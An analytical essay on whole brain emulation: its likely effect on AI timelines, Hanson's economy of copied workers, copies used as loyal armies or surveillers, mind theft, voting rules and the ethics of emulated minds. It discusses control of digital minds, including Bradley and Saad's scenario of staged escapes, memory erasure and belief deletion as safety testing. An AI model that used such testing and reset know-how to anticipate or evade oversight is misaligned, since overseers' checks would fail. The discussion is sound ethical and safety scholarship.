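Byrnes expects a connectome to reveal much less about the cortex. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, and the MICrONS project has mapped a cubic millimetre of it, so anything a whole-brain map could show about a small piece of cortex is probably available already. A connectome also records the brain at a single moment, so it might show what an animal has learned but not how it learns. He thinks only knowledge of how it learns would give AI developers something that language models lack.

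The essay gives this argument some credit, but argues that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build and probably wouldn't help much with safety. It mainly favors delaying AGI, while Byrnes thinks an indefinite delay is unrealistic and accepts a small risk of speeding AI up in return for progress on making it safe.

Byrnes is probably right that a wiring diagram alone would do little for AI. Worm researchers have had one since 1986 and still cannot reproduce the worm's learning. But the same evidence weakens his hopes for the Steering Subsystem. Neuropeptides are one reason the worm's wiring predicts its signals poorly, and the hypothalamus uses them heavily, so a map of its drives may need molecular labels as well as wiring. Byrnes accepts that a connectome would not directly show which cells are responsible for compassion.

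A related suggestion is to fund better brain scanning but not better neuron models. An emulation needs both, while a developer of brain-inspired AI might gain little from scans alone. Evolution shaped the brain's architecture to suit biological neurons, so the same architecture might not work well with the very different units in artificial networks.

The main objection is that developers could train networks to imitate brain activity without reproducing the brain's architecture. Developers would have partial data from many brains long before anyone scanned a complete human brain, and training on that data might give a network a head start, as training on text does. So far, training on brain recordings has brought only modest gains, though better data might change that. The objection applies more to recordings of activity than to maps of dead tissue, so funding the maps would carry less risk.

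### What neuroscience has contributed to AI

The forum memo sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. It finds that neuroscience strongly influenced the original idea of a neural network, which it dates to 1958, and convolutional networks, a 1989 design for processing images. Five more advances have a weak connection, including an early form of attention, a method for selecting which parts of its input a network uses. The other 13 have none, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and training on human feedback.

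Some ideas that AI seems to have borrowed from neuroscience went the other way. Temporal-difference learning, a method in which a system learns from errors in its own predictions of reward, dates from 1988. Neuroscientists reported a matching signal in dopamine neurons in 1997. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience, and that even convolutional networks relied from the start on a feature brains are unlikely to have.

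Any such list depends on what its compiler counts as a major advance, but the trend is clear enough, since both strong cases are more than 35 years old. The essay does not dispute the trend. It argues that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer AI developers much, and that an almost complete emulation would change this. The historical record can't rule that out, because nobody has come close to building such an emulation.

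### One day for $100 million

The memo uses this history to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation research would speed up AI. Let *f* be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *x* the investment and *S* the annual spending on neuroscience relevant to computation. If AGI is *T* years away, neuroscience accounts for *fT* years of the progress towards it, and the investment makes up *x*/(*ST*) of the neuroscience. The speed-up in years is then

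*fT* × *x*/(*ST*) = *fx*/*S*

The time until AGI cancels out. With *f* at 3% and *S* at about $1.5 billion, the result is 0.002 years, or a little under a day.

The memo's figures for *S* are inconsistent. It uses $1–2 billion here, but $2–4 billion in one place and $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience in another. This matters less than the assumption that a dollar of emulation research helps AI no more than an average dollar of neuroscience. That assumption conflicts with the essay's argument, because emulation research deliberately seeks the brain's learning rules. The table shows how different assumptions change the answer.

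| Assumptions | AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| The memo's low case | 0.2 days |
| The memo's central case | 0.8 days |
| Central case, but with *S* at $0.5 billion | 2 days |
| The memo's high case | 4 days |
| The investment adds one percentage point to the chance of a breakthrough worth five years | 18 days |

The last row is an illustration, though the memo does consider a breakthrough of that size. It estimates a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes one, which it calls generous and which is roughly the assumption in its high case. Someone who thinks emulation research is unusually likely to find the brain's learning rules should expect a speed-up of weeks rather than a day.

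The memo and the essay also consider different amounts of research. The memo estimates the effect of $100 million, much of which would probably go on tools and on animals far simpler than people. The essay is about a programme that comes close to success, which Schons expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, the memo's central estimate would imply that $10 billion brings AI forward by about 11 weeks. That could be too low, because the last stages of the work would reveal more than the first. A small grant for emulation research could therefore be nearly harmless even if the essay is right about where the research leads.

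### Flourish and Astera

The essay cites a company called Flourish as evidence that AI developers would seize on findings about the brain. Press reports support the essay's account of the company's funding and aims. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in June that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Deutscher cites a Wired report that about a fifth came from Bezos. Other investors included GV, Alphabet's venture arm. The neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded Flourish in 2025.

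Flourish wants to make AI that uses much less power. It estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small structures that may be key to how the cortex processes information. A French report, *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, describes the goal as finding the fundamental algorithm of thought. Deutscher reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and plans to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices before then.

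The Astera Institute has similar ambitions. In December 2025 it announced a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, with more than $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). Two months later its co-founder McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, committed over $1 billion over the next decade to developing AGI with brain-inspired designs. He describes the aim as AGI that is "safe, efficient and aligned". Astera expects the principles its neuroscientists find in the brain to guide its AI team.

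Neither organisation needs to emulate a person. Both are looking directly for what the essay's author regards as the dangerous by-product, and Flourish plans to use some of the same instruments as emulation researchers. Their funding shows that findings about how the brain learns would have eager and well-equipped users, but not that the findings would produce better AI. Investors can be wrong, and Flourish estimates that the breakthrough it hopes for is up to five years away.

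These companies also make it harder to say how much harm emulation research would add. By the memo's estimate, funding specifically for emulation is only in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, much less than Flourish has raised. If the companies would find the brain's learning rules anyway, emulation researchers could bring the discovery forward only a little. According to the essay, an unusually determined emulation project might still find them first. But the essay also says that if a company had discovered the rules and not yet built a dangerous AI with them, an emulation project would have little left to reveal, and racing to finish a human emulation might be worthwhile.

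## Emulated people copied in large numbers

Once one emulated person is running, making another takes only a copy of the file and a second set of chips. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson concludes that if such copies were cheap, they would take over most jobs and wages would collapse. His forecast depends on emulated workers costing less than AI that does the same work, which now looks unlikely. Another danger is that one person could fill an army or a police force with copies of themselves. This depends much less on price, because a ruler might pay far more than the going wage for staff who would never rebel.

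### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson assumes that cheap emulations, or "ems", arrive within about a century, when other AI is still less than halfway to human ability. He also assumes that people understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander quotes him as expecting his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10% in any case.

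Growth today is limited because factories can make machines quickly but nobody can produce skilled workers quickly, so each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. As Hanson explains in *Brain emulation economies* (2015), emulation would remove this limit, because factories could make the hardware that runs the workers as fast as they make the machines the workers use.

Copying lowers wages. Suppose an emulated programmer costs $4 an hour to run and employers pay programmers $40. Anyone who runs another copy gains $36 an hour, so people keep adding copies until the wage drops close to $4. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the running cost, or at most about $16 an hour in this example. Biological programmers would have to accept the same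 wage or stop working.

Employers would have little reason to copy anyone but the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, and he calls all the copies of one original a clan. If the emulated population reached a trillion, the average large clan would have up to a billion members. Many copies, which Hanson calls spurs, would exist for only a day or an hour. An employer could start each morning with a new copy of a saved, rested worker and end it when it grew tired, so almost no computing time would be spent on sleep. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work and to cut costs by a factor of two or three, though anything a spur learns is lost when it ends.

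Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, because workers and machines would multiply together. His book's calculations use a doubling time of one month, compared with about 15 years today. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. Biological people would earn almost nothing from work, but they would start out owning everything, so their investments could make them rich. Most ems would run about 1,000 times faster than people, and the whole era might last just one or two calendar years.

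### Growth, property and obedience

Hanson bases his estimate of the growth rate on economic history and on manufacturing. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. If the next era sped up by a similar factor, these rounded figures imply that the economy would double every three weeks to three months, while his book gives a range of one week to one month. Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from. In manufacturing, machine shops can already make a quantity of machinery equal to their own in one to three months.

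The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objects that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources, would slow such growth. If ems were bad at any crucial task, biological people would have to do it at their usual pace. This objection is convincing against a monthly doubling, because a machine shop that copies itself still needs ore, power and land. Caplan also says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, but bottlenecks alone don't justify a limit that low.

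He is also worried about human property. Hanson hopes that ems would leave it alone because they would depend on the same legal and financial systems, and because retired ems, who would run slowly to save money, would be just as vulnerable as humans. Caplan replies that small risks add up when ems live through millennia in each calendar year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over 100 generations would be

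1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year would contain about 40 generations of 25 years, which lowers the figure to 18%. Both results treat the risk in each generation as independent, but property laws may become less likely to fail the longer they last. Even so, an arrangement that looks stable to ems could collapse within a few years for biological people.

Caplan doubts that ems would rebel at all, because employers would copy humble workaholics who do as they are told. But if such docile ems did most of the work and staffed the police, whoever controlled them would never face a strike or a mutiny. Slate Star Codex describes an even stronger form of control, in which employers operate the reward centres of their workers' simulated brains. Hanson expects little slavery, since there is not much profit in owning workers who earn barely more than they cost to run.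 This argument does not apply to someone who wants slaves for power rather than profit.

### Competition from synthetic AI

The main objection to Hanson's scenario is that synthetic AI would arrive first and do the work more cheaply. One of his most uncertain assumptions, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), is that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years and relied on informal conversations with experts, who told him their fields had come 5–10% of the way in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Progress since 2016 has made this estimate look very poor.

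Emulated workers are far from competing on cost even with biological ones. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running one at about $40,000 an hour. To match a wage of $40 an hour, that cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings.

The time this takes depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts the halving time of the energy needed for one operation at 1.57 years, and rejects physicist Lawrence Krauss's figure of three years. The table applies both rates to three starting costs. The lowest comes from Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, where 41 forecasters estimated the cost of an hour of the first emulation's experience. The highest is the upper estimate for a human brain model that keeps all its synapses.

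| Starting cost per hour | Halvings needed to reach $40 | Years at 1.57 years each | Years at 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,300 | 7.1 | 11 | 21 |
| $40,000 | 10.0 | 16 | 30 |
| $125,000 | 11.6 | 18 | 35 |

The Metaculus figure is for the time when the first emulation runs, so the 11 to 21 years would start then. It also ranges from $90 to $236,000. Both rates cover only energy, which is part of the cost of renting a chip, so prices may fall more slowly. At $40, an emulation would still cost as much as one biological worker. Reaching the earlier example's $4 would take another three or four halvings.

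Cheaper chips would not help emulations catch up with AI, because AI runs on the same chips. According to the memo, the 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, whatever the chips cost. The gap is wider for a finished piece of work. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much.

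Emulations could catch up only if someone made them much smaller, for example by training a compact network to imitate one. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough for the brain's cognitive work, 300 to 1,000 times fewer than the detailed emulation needs. But a compressed copy might behave like the person for a few seconds and still drift from them over months. There would also be less reason to call the network an emulation as it got smaller.

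Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he claims more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change than on how likely that is. This is a fair defence of the book as a conditional forecast, but the condition probably won't be met unless governments hold back synthetic AI and allow emulation.

### Copies as a superorganism

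Even a small number of expensive copies could matter if they worked toward a single goal. In 2010 Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

Part of the advantage is economic. Workers who accept deletion can be spurs, copies that are deleted after a short task, and an employer can always start them from a saved state in which they were at their sharpest. Their group can also run risky experiments, such as training a million copies of one person in different ways, keeping the copy that performs best and deleting the others. A worker who valued their own life would try to escape this. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in output lets one group outbid the rest for computers, so self-interested emulations could no longer afford to run. If a country banned these methods,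 a neighbour's economy might soon outgrow its own.

The political advantage of copying is loyalty. A government could put copies of one saved mind through staged situations, choose a version whose motives it trusted, and fill the army, the police and the civil service with copies of that version. After a short period of work, a fresh copy would replace each one before its views could change. Shulman points out that there could be enough of these copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents.

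Staffing a government with copies of one emulated person would remove checks that limit any human ruler. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, officials leak documents, and a dictator's successor may change course. These checks depend on the ruler needing people who think for themselves. Copies started from one saved state would tend to refuse or obey together because they would share one person's conscience. The government could also keep testing saved states until it found one that obeyed.

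Shulman imagines two powers with weapons so destructive that whoever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Self-interested people would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. The same threat might not deter members of a superorganism, who might see the losses as no worse than routine deletion because the victors could replace the dead as soon as they had built new hardware.

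For any of this to work, the copies need unusual motives:

- Each copy must accept its own deletion. It may believe that it survives in the other copies, or it may value the shared aim above its life, as some soldiers do.
- The copies must share an aim that does not make them rivals, such as victory for their country.
- A copy must care about the copies made alongside it as well as those made from it.
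- Its willingness has to last until the end, after experiences that the version who agreed to deletion never had.

The third condition may be the easiest to meet. Shulman notes that someone who cares equally about two future copies of themselves has a reason to make those copies care about each other. Frequent resets help with the last condition, but they erase whatever the copies have learned.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that a group that kept returning to a single version would lose too much, because copies assigned to different tasks would adapt to them and there may be no way to merge what they learned into one mind. He adds that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that ordinary contracts offer most of the same gains. For instance, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.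 He expects em organisations to be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason for one to cover the world.

His reply works well for an economy, where firms have to adapt and invent. It is weaker for police and soldiers, because a ruler may care more about obedience than new ideas, so a superorganism could hold on to power even if it were bad at business.

The same loyalty could also keep the peace. Shulman imagines two distrustful countries sending joint inspection teams, with copies from each side, into each other's territory. Any member could report a violation, but the team could send only short, public messages. Resetting the inspectors afterwards would erase their memory of any secrets they had seen. Such teams could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or on reckless changes to emulated minds. They could equally well enforce a permanent dictatorship, so the outcome would depend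 heavily on who was copied first.

### Stolen minds and plentiful hardware

An emulation stored as a file can be stolen. The thief would get a trained worker and every secret that person knows, and could interrogate fresh copies until one talked. Hanson expects most emulations to fear this "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture and slavery.

Their size would give the first emulations some protection against theft. Copying 3 to 5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about three to five days, and the thief would then need thousands of chips to run the copy. Both obstacles would shrink as models became more compact and chips improved.

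A central question in Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) is whether computing time would be easy to steal. They argue that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if they can't. A thief could then run copies of a stolen mind on other people's computers, and whoever was best at breaking into them would have the most copies.

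Their advice on publishing research also depends on whether computers can be made secure. Sharing emulation technology openly should make it safer if computers are secure, but could add to the danger if computers are deeply insecure. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to expect that computers can be made secure.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes a way to protect digital people even from an attacker who has their code. Cryptography built into the program would let a digital person control their own surroundings and prevent anyone from rewinding or duplicating them without permission. This would be very expensive today, and he expects it to stay too expensive for most digital people. It would also conflict with plans to keep emulated people safe by testing and restarting them, since operators would need the person's consent to do either.

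Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. By the memo's figures, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people. If the first emulation arrived after costs had halved ten more times, chips of the same total value could run about two million. The first group with a working scan could then have a large workforce, or an army, before anyone else had time to respond.

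AI companies are adding to this stock of hardware, so the possible jump grows whether or not anyone works on emulation. This is an argument for developing emulation quickly, but emulation research might also help AI developers. Going slower could reduce that risk while increasing the risk of a larger jump.

Conflict between emulated populations could be unusually destructive. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few huge, dense cities, which he thinks would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a few large bombs could destroy the entire population of such cities. Back-up copies stored elsewhere would preserve the people only if someone still had the hardware to run them.

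### Votes for people who can be copied

Elections rely on the fact that nobody can create adult voters at will. Suppose a town has 10,000 biological voters and gives every running emulation a vote. At $4 an hour per copy, a candidate could win by running 10,001 copies of themselves for the hour it takes to vote, which would cost about $40,000. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so if the copies only had to exist to be counted, the candidate could run them at a thousandth of human speed for about $40.

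Hanson agrees that giving each em one vote would work badly, but thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would have 1,000 times the voting power of one at human speed. The $40 trick would fail, because slow copies would have almost no weight. The $40,000 version would still succeed, because votes would be proportional to spending on hardware. Officials would also have to monitor how fast each em was running, which Hanson accepts would be intrusive.

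The forum post *3. Uploading* proposes counting originals instead. Each biological person has one vote, which passes to their emulation after a destructive scan. If the emulation makes copies, they all share that vote, so nobody gains power by copying themselves.

The rule for dividing a vote among copies affects how much influence each one has. Suppose Ann has two copies, A and B, with half a vote each, and B makes nine more copies of itself. If all 11 now get equal shares, B and its copies control ten elevenths of Ann's vote, and A's share falls from a half to one eleventh without A doing anything. If each copy can divide only its own share, A keeps its half, and B and its nine copies get a twentieth each. The second rule is fairer to A, but it requires a reliable record of who was copied from whom.

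Giving one vote to each original person, regardless of the number of copies, protects biological people from being outvoted but leaves emulated people with little political power. In Hanson's economy, the 1,000 largest clans would do most of the world's work but share only 1,000 votes, while biological people would have billions. Copies that had lived apart for decades might also have little in common politically. Whether each would deserve a full vote depends on what society owes to copied workers.

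Denying them votes could be dangerous too. The post's author argues in the comments that technological societies cannot safely have a large, resentful class, because sabotage gets easier as technology improves. A commenter replied that operators could switch troublemakers off or copy them less often. That may be true, but being able to do so would remove another check on rulers, who listen to people without power partly because they fear unrest.

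### Human values and other people's interests

A perfect emulation of a person would have human values, but those include ambition and a preference for one's own family, friends and country. Wanting something for oneself is very different from wanting other people to have it. *3. Uploading* gives the example of Stalin, who had human values and was not aligned with the people he ruled. Societies have courts and locks because people with normal human motives harm one another.

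Two critiques of emulation disagree about whether emulated people are aligned. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls an emulated person "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", compared with an AI that cares nothing for humans. *3. Uploading* says emulated people are not aligned at all, compared with an AI that wants only what is best for everyone. Both can be right, because a copy of a decent person is unlikely to wipe out humanity but may well favour some people over others, and a million copies would all favour the same people.

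Choosing a kind volunteer would reduce the risk, but how people behave among equals is limited evidence of how they would use great power. The post cites the poor record of autocrats, though it notes that people who seize power may be unrepresentative. If several people were copied, they could restrain one another only until one person's copies controlled most of the hardware and outnumbered the rest.

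The post's solution is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulated person. That would defeat the purpose of building emulated people first, which was to have them work out how to make such an AI.

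## What would be owed to emulated animals and people

No test can show whether an emulation feels anything, so anyone who runs one needs a rule for how to treat it. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that researchers assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original brain had, and treat it accordingly, unless they have good evidence otherwise. Emulated mice and people would then get the care due to their biological counterparts.

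Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, supports this kind of caution with an example. Two pest exterminators are about to release gas into a sealed building when one hears what might be knocking. The other asks if it could have been the wind, learns that it could, and wants to start at once. That would be reckless, because being unsure whether someone is inside is a reason to check. Bostrom thinks precautions make particular sense when they take little money or effort.

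### Flies and mice

Sandberg's rule requires little of someone who emulates a fly. According to Bostrom, British licensing of animal experiments covers living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, so an emulated fly treated like a laboratory fly would have almost no protection. The existing fly model has no hunger and cannot learn, so it is also less likely than a real fly to have experiences. However, a laboratory could run millions of copies, so the number of emulated flies could matter more than any single one.

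An emulated mouse is a harder case. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, gives the example of pinching its tail. An experimenter who did this to a live mouse would need a good reason and should relieve the pain if possible. Bostrom suggests adapting the "Three Rs" of animal research to digital creatures: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used and refine the methods to limit distress.

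Refinement could be easier with an emulated mouse than with a live one. Unless the experiment was about pain, the experimenter could block the simulated signals from the mouse's pain-sensing neurons without the side effects of a drug. Reduction is harder to define. If a laboratory restarts one saved mouse 1,000 times and pinches its tail each time, it has used one file but may have caused 1,000 separate pains, so counting runs is safer than counting files.

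Treating an emulation like a live animal protects it only as well as the rules protect live animals. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but also a financial interest in abuse happening.

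Sandberg's rule forbids only experiments too cruel to do on a live mouse, so it does not count against replacing live mice with emulated ones. If a drug trial needs 1,000 mice, using 1,000 emulations is no worse under the rule, and much better if they feel nothing. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect emulation as the ideal laboratory animal. The rule allows this use, which answers the main objection to it, that it could hold up research that would spare live animals.

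The rule would prevent some valuable experiments. Researchers also tend to assume that simulations are exempt from such limits. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 simulation study of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, which includes a passing remark that virtual interventions have no limitations. That assumption is reasonable for a rough model but would be dangerous for an accurate emulation of a patient.

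Greely, in *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, describes the same dilemma for physical stand-ins such as brain tissue grown from stem cells. Scientists want them because ethics limits research on people, but a stand-in that is "too good" may deserve similar protection. Emulation would not spare animals at first. According to Inverse, Sandberg expects the work to begin with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies before moving on to mice.

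### A human emulation that goes wrong

The first human emulation will probably have faults. It might be in pain or too confused to understand a question, and damaged speech circuits might prevent it from complaining. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that synapses missed in processing the scan could erase or distort memories, so the person would wake with a form of amnesia. Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of tests.

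Under Sandberg's rule, the operators should not assume that a silent emulation is well. They can read every simulated neuron, so they could look for patterns of activity that accompany pain in living people. But Bradley and Saad point out that a malfunctioning emulation may be in states that no human brain has been in, so the usual signs could be missing or mean something else. Disabling its pain system in advance might also damage its ability to function.

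The safest response to suspected distress is to pause the emulation and keep the file. Pausing stops any suffering and leaves open the possibility of repair. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked when it would be right to end such an emulation, and whether to store it indefinitely instead. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a file of 3 to 5 petabytes would cost $720,000 to $1.2 million a year, about 0.1% of the cost of running the emulation around the clock. A fund of $24 million to $40 million that earned 3% a year after inflation could pay for storage permanently.

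A project could set that money aside before the scan. It could also ask the volunteer what to do if the emulation woke up damaged: how long to attempt repairs, who should decide, and whether they would prefer deletion to centuries in storage. These instructions would resemble those people leave for doctors in case they lose the ability to decide. They would be difficult to apply if the emulation seemed content but was too impaired to remember or understand them.

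### Consent, ownership and deletion

A volunteer for a destructive scan has to consent to dying and to whatever happens to the emulation afterwards. Consenting to die in this way resembles consenting to an assisted death, except that the hope of waking up may influence the decision. The volunteer should therefore know how many animal emulations have failed, and that philosophers disagree about whether the person who wakes would be the volunteer.

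Consent on behalf of the emulation is less straightforward. If the emulation is the same person, the volunteer's agreement carries over, but so does the right to withdraw that research participants normally have. If it is someone new, the volunteer could not consent for it in the ordinary sense, just as parents cannot sign an employment contract for a child's adult life. In either case, the operators should ask each emulation again when it wakes and accept a refusal. It would be unfair to restart it and rephrase the question until it agreed.

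Whoever owns the data or the hardware has power over the emulated person. McKenzie and colleagues warn that someone without your interests at heart might control the system running your mind, and add that people who expect the emulation to be them have more reason to worry. Sandberg proposed strict privacy protection for emulated people, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. The original scan needs protection too, because a company that kept it could start another copy even if the emulated person owned all the hardware they ran on.

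Deletion can cause different degrees of loss. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity, but that an emulation can have a "partial death". If operators delete an emulated person and restore them from a backup made six months earlier, the person loses only six months of memories. If operators delete the last running copy and every saved file, the loss is total. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) raises an intermediate case, in which one of several copies ends while the others continue. If the copies have lived apart for ten years, the survivors have none of the deleted copy's memories or friendships from that time.

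*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggests that emulated people might have a different moral status from biological people even if nobody ever learns whether emulations are conscious. It explores the possibility that quantum physics prevents anyone from copying a living brain exactly, whereas a program can be copied and restored. This could make deleting a backed-up emulation less serious than killing a person. It would not excuse hurting an emulation, because a backup does not lessen a running copy's pain.

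A reset that erases memories causes the same kind of loss as a partial death, and operators may want to do one every month. A pause erases nothing, but someone paused for ten years would wake to find that their children were adults. Gizmodo mentions a possible right to run in real time, so that emulated people can keep up with everyone else. Someone might reasonably agree to one pause for repairs but not to being switched off for most of the century.

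### When safety measures are also wrongs

Bradley and Saad argue that making an AI system safe is in tension with treating it well whenever the system's interests matter morally. They use a whole-brain emulation as their main example because it would clearly deserve moral consideration, and because nobody yet has a commercial reason to deny that it does. They then extend the argument to advanced successors of today's language models.

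In their story, set in 2080, the company OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma. Her first settings are averages from the scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. She is barely coherent at first, but after the equivalent of millions of years of adjustment she thinks as well as a normal adult. OpenMind then stages temptations and false escapes, erases her memories and alters her mind whenever she makes an undesirable choice. Finally, it sells copies of her, including special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

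Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Four of them are particularly relevant to the plan to have emulated people work on AI safety.

**Destruction.** OpenMind deletes many versions of Emma, and by ordinary moral standards destroying a person is a serious wrong. Self-defence would not justify deleting the early versions, which were too confused to threaten anyone. Bradley and Saad compare deleting the later ones to assassinating innocent scientists on the grounds that their abilities could one day cause a catastrophe. The company also created the danger. A project that tested an emulated volunteer, disliked the result and deleted that version would be open to the same objection.

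**Deception.** An emulated person who knows about a test can behave well just to be released, so testers have a reason to make the test look real. They might let an emulated researcher believe that a colleague had smuggled them out of the laboratory, then watch what the researcher did. After release, the operators would have a reason to leave the researcher unsure whether the outside world was another test. Few people would accept living with that uncertainty for years.

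**Brainwashing.** When Emma starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. The operators of an emulated volunteer could get the same result without editing any synapses. If the volunteer began to ask for the right to vote, they could restore last month's version.

**Exploitation.** Emma works without pay, and OpenMind has shaped her willingness to do so. Bradley and Saad doubt that a salary would solve the problem, because she cannot look for another employer, has no ready access to her money and never freely agreed to the job. If a company ran an emulated person for years to produce training examples for a much cheaper model, the person would be training their own replacement and might be switched off once it worked. The hundreds of millions of dollars the company spent on running them would not be a wage, just as a prison's spending on food and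 guards is not a wage for its inmates.

Bradley and Saad add an eleventh challenge: to show that nothing else is wrong with the treatment. An emulation in an unfamiliar mental state might suffer in ways that humans cannot imagine. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems until someone has solved these problems, though they do not claim that safe and ethical development is impossible.

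### Replies to the argument

The scale of Emma's training is unrealistic. At one stage, OpenMind puts her through about 10 million years of experience in just under two calendar years. That would take about five million copies running at human speed, far more than the world's present AI chips could run. Bradley and Saad say they are not making a prediction, and most of the wrongs they list would still be wrongs if they happened only once.

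Scale does affect Bradley and Saad's argument from uncertainty. They think it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance to Emma's interests mattering as much as a human's, and say that even 1% would be enough to require a justification. Her copies later go through about 10 billion years of testing, so a 1% chance gives an expected 100 million years of mistreatment. If ten emulated researchers worked for 20 years each, the same calculation would give two years. For a small project, the argument depends less on the total than on whether anyone should take a 1% risk of gravely wronging a person. Bradley and Saad note that airlines are not allowed to take risks anywhere near that large.

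A better reply is that an emulated volunteer could consent before being emulated. Bradley and Saad say that Emma could not consent to the process that created her ability to consent, but a volunteer is already a competent adult before the scan and could agree to surveillance, limited deception and occasional resets. People in drug trials also agree not to know whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, but they can leave the trial, and they learn the truth at the end. An ethical project would have to offer emulated volunteers the same, even if one asked to stop during a staged test without knowing it was staged.

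Respecting emulated people's rights would make the emulation plan less cruel but also less safe, because operators would lose some of the freedom to test and restart emulations that the plan relies on. If they honoured every refusal and kept every version, they could not run every test they wanted or delete a dangerous version. They could pause it, but that would mean confining someone who might have done nothing wrong.

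Some philosophers have suggested designing AI to want to do its work. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the sun because its makers gave it that desire. They reply that Emma could not be created with fixed values from the start, and that a decent creator would let a mind reflect on its values and change them. A project that emulates a volunteer could choose someone who already wanted the work instead of engineering that desire, but it would still have to let the emulation change its mind.

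Offsetting harm with pleasure is less promising. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's point that someone who punches a colleague still wrongs her, even if he once supported her pay rise. Pleasure given to a later copy also does not benefit an earlier one that the company deleted.

A company might instead argue that if it does not build emulations, a less scrupulous rival will. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning is self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it gives the others more reason to race. This is a good answer to the leading company, but a company that is behind has less control over whether there is a race.

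Other proposals aim to protect digital minds while they work. Backups would make deletion less final, but Bradley and Saad object that backups multiply the number of people created and that somebody has to keep the backups safe indefinitely. A welfare officer inside the company could speak for an emulated worker but would have no authority over the customers, courts and governments that affect the worker's life.

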